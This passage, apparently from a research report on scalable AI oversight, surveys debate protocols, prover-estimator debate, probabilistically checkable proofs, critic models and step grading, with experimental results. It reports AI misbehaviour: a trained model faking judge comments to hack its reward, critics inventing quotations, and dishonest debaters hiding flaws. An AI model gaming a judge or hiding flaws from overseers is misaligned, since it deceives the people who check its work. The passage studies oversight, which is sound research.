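An obfuscated argument resembles a composite error because an overseer can check many pieces, find nothing wrong, and still accept a false conclusion. But the overseer could find the flaw in an obfuscated argument by checking a single step, if anyone knew which one, while finding a composite error requires checking parts together. A long answer can have both problems if its only flaw is one faulty connection between parts, among thousands of connections.

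Random checks work only if a few mistakes wouldn't overturn the conclusion. If a single flawed step ruins a 1,000-step argument, checking ten random steps has a 1% chance of finding it. If the conclusion is false only when at least 100 steps are wrong, ten checks have about a 65% chance of finding a flaw, and 44 checks have a 99% chance. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough or robust enough for random checks to work. They believe many important decisions can't be justified with such arguments.

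### Writing out every step

One reply is to make the debater write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can then examine every step, so the debater can't hide a flaw in an unstated one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the judge needs to consult people only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. The honest debater's work stays manageable even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

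Because human judgments vary, the paper also proves a result for a version of debate in which debaters state probabilities. In its example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one study as flawed. The model predicts that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If the opponent disputes this, human raters examine the study, and the model wins if close to 75% agree.

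Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. If every judgment's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount, where K is the argument's sensitivity. The number of human judgments needed is proportional to K², so the method saves a lot of work only when K is small.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in terms people can judge may be far too long for an AI to write, even if the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would not have to write it all out if they split it only where they disagree, but that brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

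### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper, tries to avoid both problems. One model, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only states how likely claims are to be true:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states a probability for it.
2. The prover divides the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
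4. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low, as measured against the new probabilities.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

The estimator can do well without finding the flaw. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same thing in the next round, the error falls to about one point, and the reward is tiny. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can match the prover in this way on average, with comparable effort.

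An honest prover can win only if the argument is stable. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the combined conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Two examples show the difference:

- **Majority of studies:** Two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong. If each has a 25% chance of being wrong, the majority can fail with a probability of up to 100%, so ρ = 4.
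- **Ten necessary claims:** A conclusion depends on all ten claims being true. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can fail with a probability of up to 10%, so ρ = 10.

The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is about 4³ = 64 debates for an argument as stable as the majority of studies, and 10³ = 1,000 for one with ten necessary claims in each round. The second argument has exactly 1,000 claims at the lowest level, so debate saves nothing over checking them all. Composite errors often occur in arguments like the second, as when a legal brief's conclusion depends entirely on whether a ruling supports one rule.

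The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, because it needs a probability for every combination. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and 100 have about 10³⁰. Covering every combination lets the estimator represent how the subclaims are linked, but it limits the method to a few subclaims at a time.

An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof. The guarantee still holds only on average over many questions, so individual verdicts can be wrong.

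The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This is safer than accepting false ones, but it rules out most long mathematical arguments, where one wrong step can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on evidence.

### Managing without an opponent

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of which must be truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single model is sometimes enough. The model answers a question by querying a person or a database many times and combining the results by a fixed formal rule. It proves mathematically that its answer follows from the results, and the overseer checks the results by repeating a few of the queries.

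A proof covers the links between the results, and the overseer spot-checks the results themselves. This works if the answer would stay the same even if a small share of the results were wrong. If that share is 5%, the overseer needs a number of queries proportional to 1/0.05 = 20, however many queries the model made.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can work for every task. If the answer depends on every query being correct, the overseer has to repeat them all. They argue that because people make mistakes, answers based on human judgment should be robust to those mistakes anyway, and that asking several people the same question can achieve this. But this doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, such as accepting a citation because the case is real.

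### Proofs that a few random checks can test

For formal claims, the PCP theorem (short for "probabilistically checkable proofs") gets around the problem of the single hidden flaw. It shows that a proof that a computer can check quickly can be written in a longer form in which a few random checks are likely to expose any false claim.

Map coloring is a standard example. The claim is that three colors are enough to color a map so that no two neighboring countries match. An ordinary proof lists each country's color. If the map has 1,000 borders and the colors match across only one, checking one random border finds the error 0.1% of the time.

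The solution is to spread every mistake across the whole proof. Suppose the proof is a list of ten numbers. Exactly one polynomial (a formula such as 3x² + 2x + 1) with powers up to x⁹ takes these ten values at ten chosen points. The prover writes down this polynomial's values at 1,000 points instead of the ten numbers. Two different such polynomials agree at nine points at most, so changing even one of the ten numbers changes at least 991 of the 1,000 values. Checking one random point is then almost certain to reveal a difference.

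A dishonest prover could supply values that don't come from any polynomial, so the verifier also has to test for that. In one common test, the prover supplies two tables for a polynomial with several variables. One lists its value at each point, and the other describes its values along each line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, and checks whether the tables agree there.

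Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) note that a verifier can read as few as three bits of the encoded proof. A single test may miss a false proof, but if each test catches it half the time, 20 independent tests all miss it only about once in a million times. *On the Work of Madhu Sudan*, about one of the researchers who proved the PCP theorem, compares the encoding to an error-correcting code, which protects a message from noise. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, by Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), gives the simplest algebraic proof so far. Its instructions for the verifier and the prover take about a page each, and another researcher has formalized the proof in Lean.

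The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that local checks can't catch composite errors. Computer scientists call the theorem's tests "local" because each one reads only a few places, but it also compares those places with each other. In this report's terms, the tests are small joint checks. The encoding ensures that a false claim fails many of them.

An overseer can't use this method on an ordinary essay or legal brief, because the encoding needs a formal rule for what counts as correct, and no such rule exists for whether a ruling supports a claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that the theorem fails if checking the proof requires consulting a black box, such as a person whose judgments nobody can express as a program. This is why much of the theory of AI oversight uses competing debaters instead.

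### Does debate help people and weaker models?

The theory assumes that judges respond correctly to what they read, but real judges have opinions and make mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate in short turns. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and answered the judge's questions.

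| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with weighted votes from several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The debate group also started less accurate than the consultancy group, so it had more errors to correct. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

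Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Most other settings showed no comparable gain. Newer models may be better judges, but an overseer can't assume a method that helps people will also help a weaker model.

In older experiments, debate succeeded partly because it gave judges evidence they lacked: they had to answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several such comparisons, in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too.

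### A single critic can be enough

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges that could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. The table shows how debate changed the judge's score compared with hearing only the proposer. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct answers and one for recognizing wrong ones.

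| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings with large gains, judges caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers and rejected correct ones about as often as before, so an answer they flagged was more likely to be wrong. Elasky and colleagues found two differences that may explain why the other two pairings gained less, though with only five pairings the explanation is tentative. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the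 judge, and the judge often summarized the disagreement without checking it.

Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. An overseer may need less effort to find broken links between parts with one good critic than with a full debate. A critic's claim that a DOI belongs to another paper, for example, takes one lookup to confirm.

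Critics can help human reviewers too. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticize. In another study they cite, debate did best of four oversight games, but overseers succeeded less often in all four as the systems they oversaw grew stronger relative to them. Better critics are promising, but they may not improve fast enough to keep up with the models they check.

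The weakest judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered stronger judges' results by 2.8% and 3.7%.

### Training with a critic

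Training against an imperfect judge can teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic would prevent this. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style math problems. A weaker Gemini model judged the solutions without seeing the right answers. In the debate version, the model being trained also learned to act as a critic, and in that role it received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution.

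Without a critic, the model learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge. These appeared in nearly all of its solutions by 60% of the way through training, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy with a critic was 74.7%, slightly above the 72.6% reached without one and below the 77.3% reached when training used the right answers.

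The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests, long critiques won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. With an even weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely said the solution had misread the problem. Letting the first model reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. The team believes critics will exploit judges unless the rules restrict them, but a short word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

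### Grading each step or the whole answer

Another option is to grade each step of an answer, which researchers call process supervision. Unlike factored cognition, it treats the steps as a sequence in which later steps depend on earlier ones. How well it catches composite errors depends on what the grader sees. Suppose a shop has five boxes of 12 pens and eight loose pens, and a model works out the total as follows:

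1. 5 × 12 = 60.
2. 60 − 8 = 52.
3. The shop has 52 pens.

Both calculations are correct, so a grader who sees only one line at a time and checks the arithmetic will accept them. A grader who also reads the question will notice that the model should have added the loose pens. A grader who knows the right answer, 68, can reject the total without reading the steps, but would also accept a correct total reached by bad reasoning.

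Kenton and colleagues had the model write its solutions in short numbered steps, but the judge still decided only whether the final answer was right. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with the model's reasoning. The experiment shows that dividing an answer into steps doesn't by itself help a weak judge, but it didn't test how well a judge would do by grading every step.

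Grading every step also makes false alarms more likely. If a grader has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, independently of the others, then about 63% of 100-step answers with no errors will get at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). An overseer who rejects every flagged answer would reject most of the correct ones.

### What an overseer needs to check links

An overseer needs access to the records that show whether a link holds. Debaters can direct a judge to the right page of a ruling, but if that page is in a closed legal database, the judge has to trust a debater's account of it. This is risky, as the invented quotations in Kenton's experiment show. The records must also be complete enough that gaps don't cause false alarms.

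The overseer also needs a low false positive rate, and how low depends on how many links the checker tests. A checker that tests all 4,950 pairs in an answer and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones will raise about 50 false alarms. If one link is broken and the checker finds it, only about one flag in 50 will be right. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need around four hours for one answer. With the same false positive rate, the 40 checks that cover the 20 references would raise fewer than one false alarm per answer on average. Finding out which links matter therefore reduces false alarms as well as the number of checks.

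Finally, someone has to review the flags and check them against the source. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges could see the whole problem but often failed to check the critic's objection. Adding reviewers can help, but discussion among them can also spread mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' tests with panels of similar AI judges, minorities that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern. Asking reviewers to record their verdicts before they discuss a flag would at least preserve a correct minority view.
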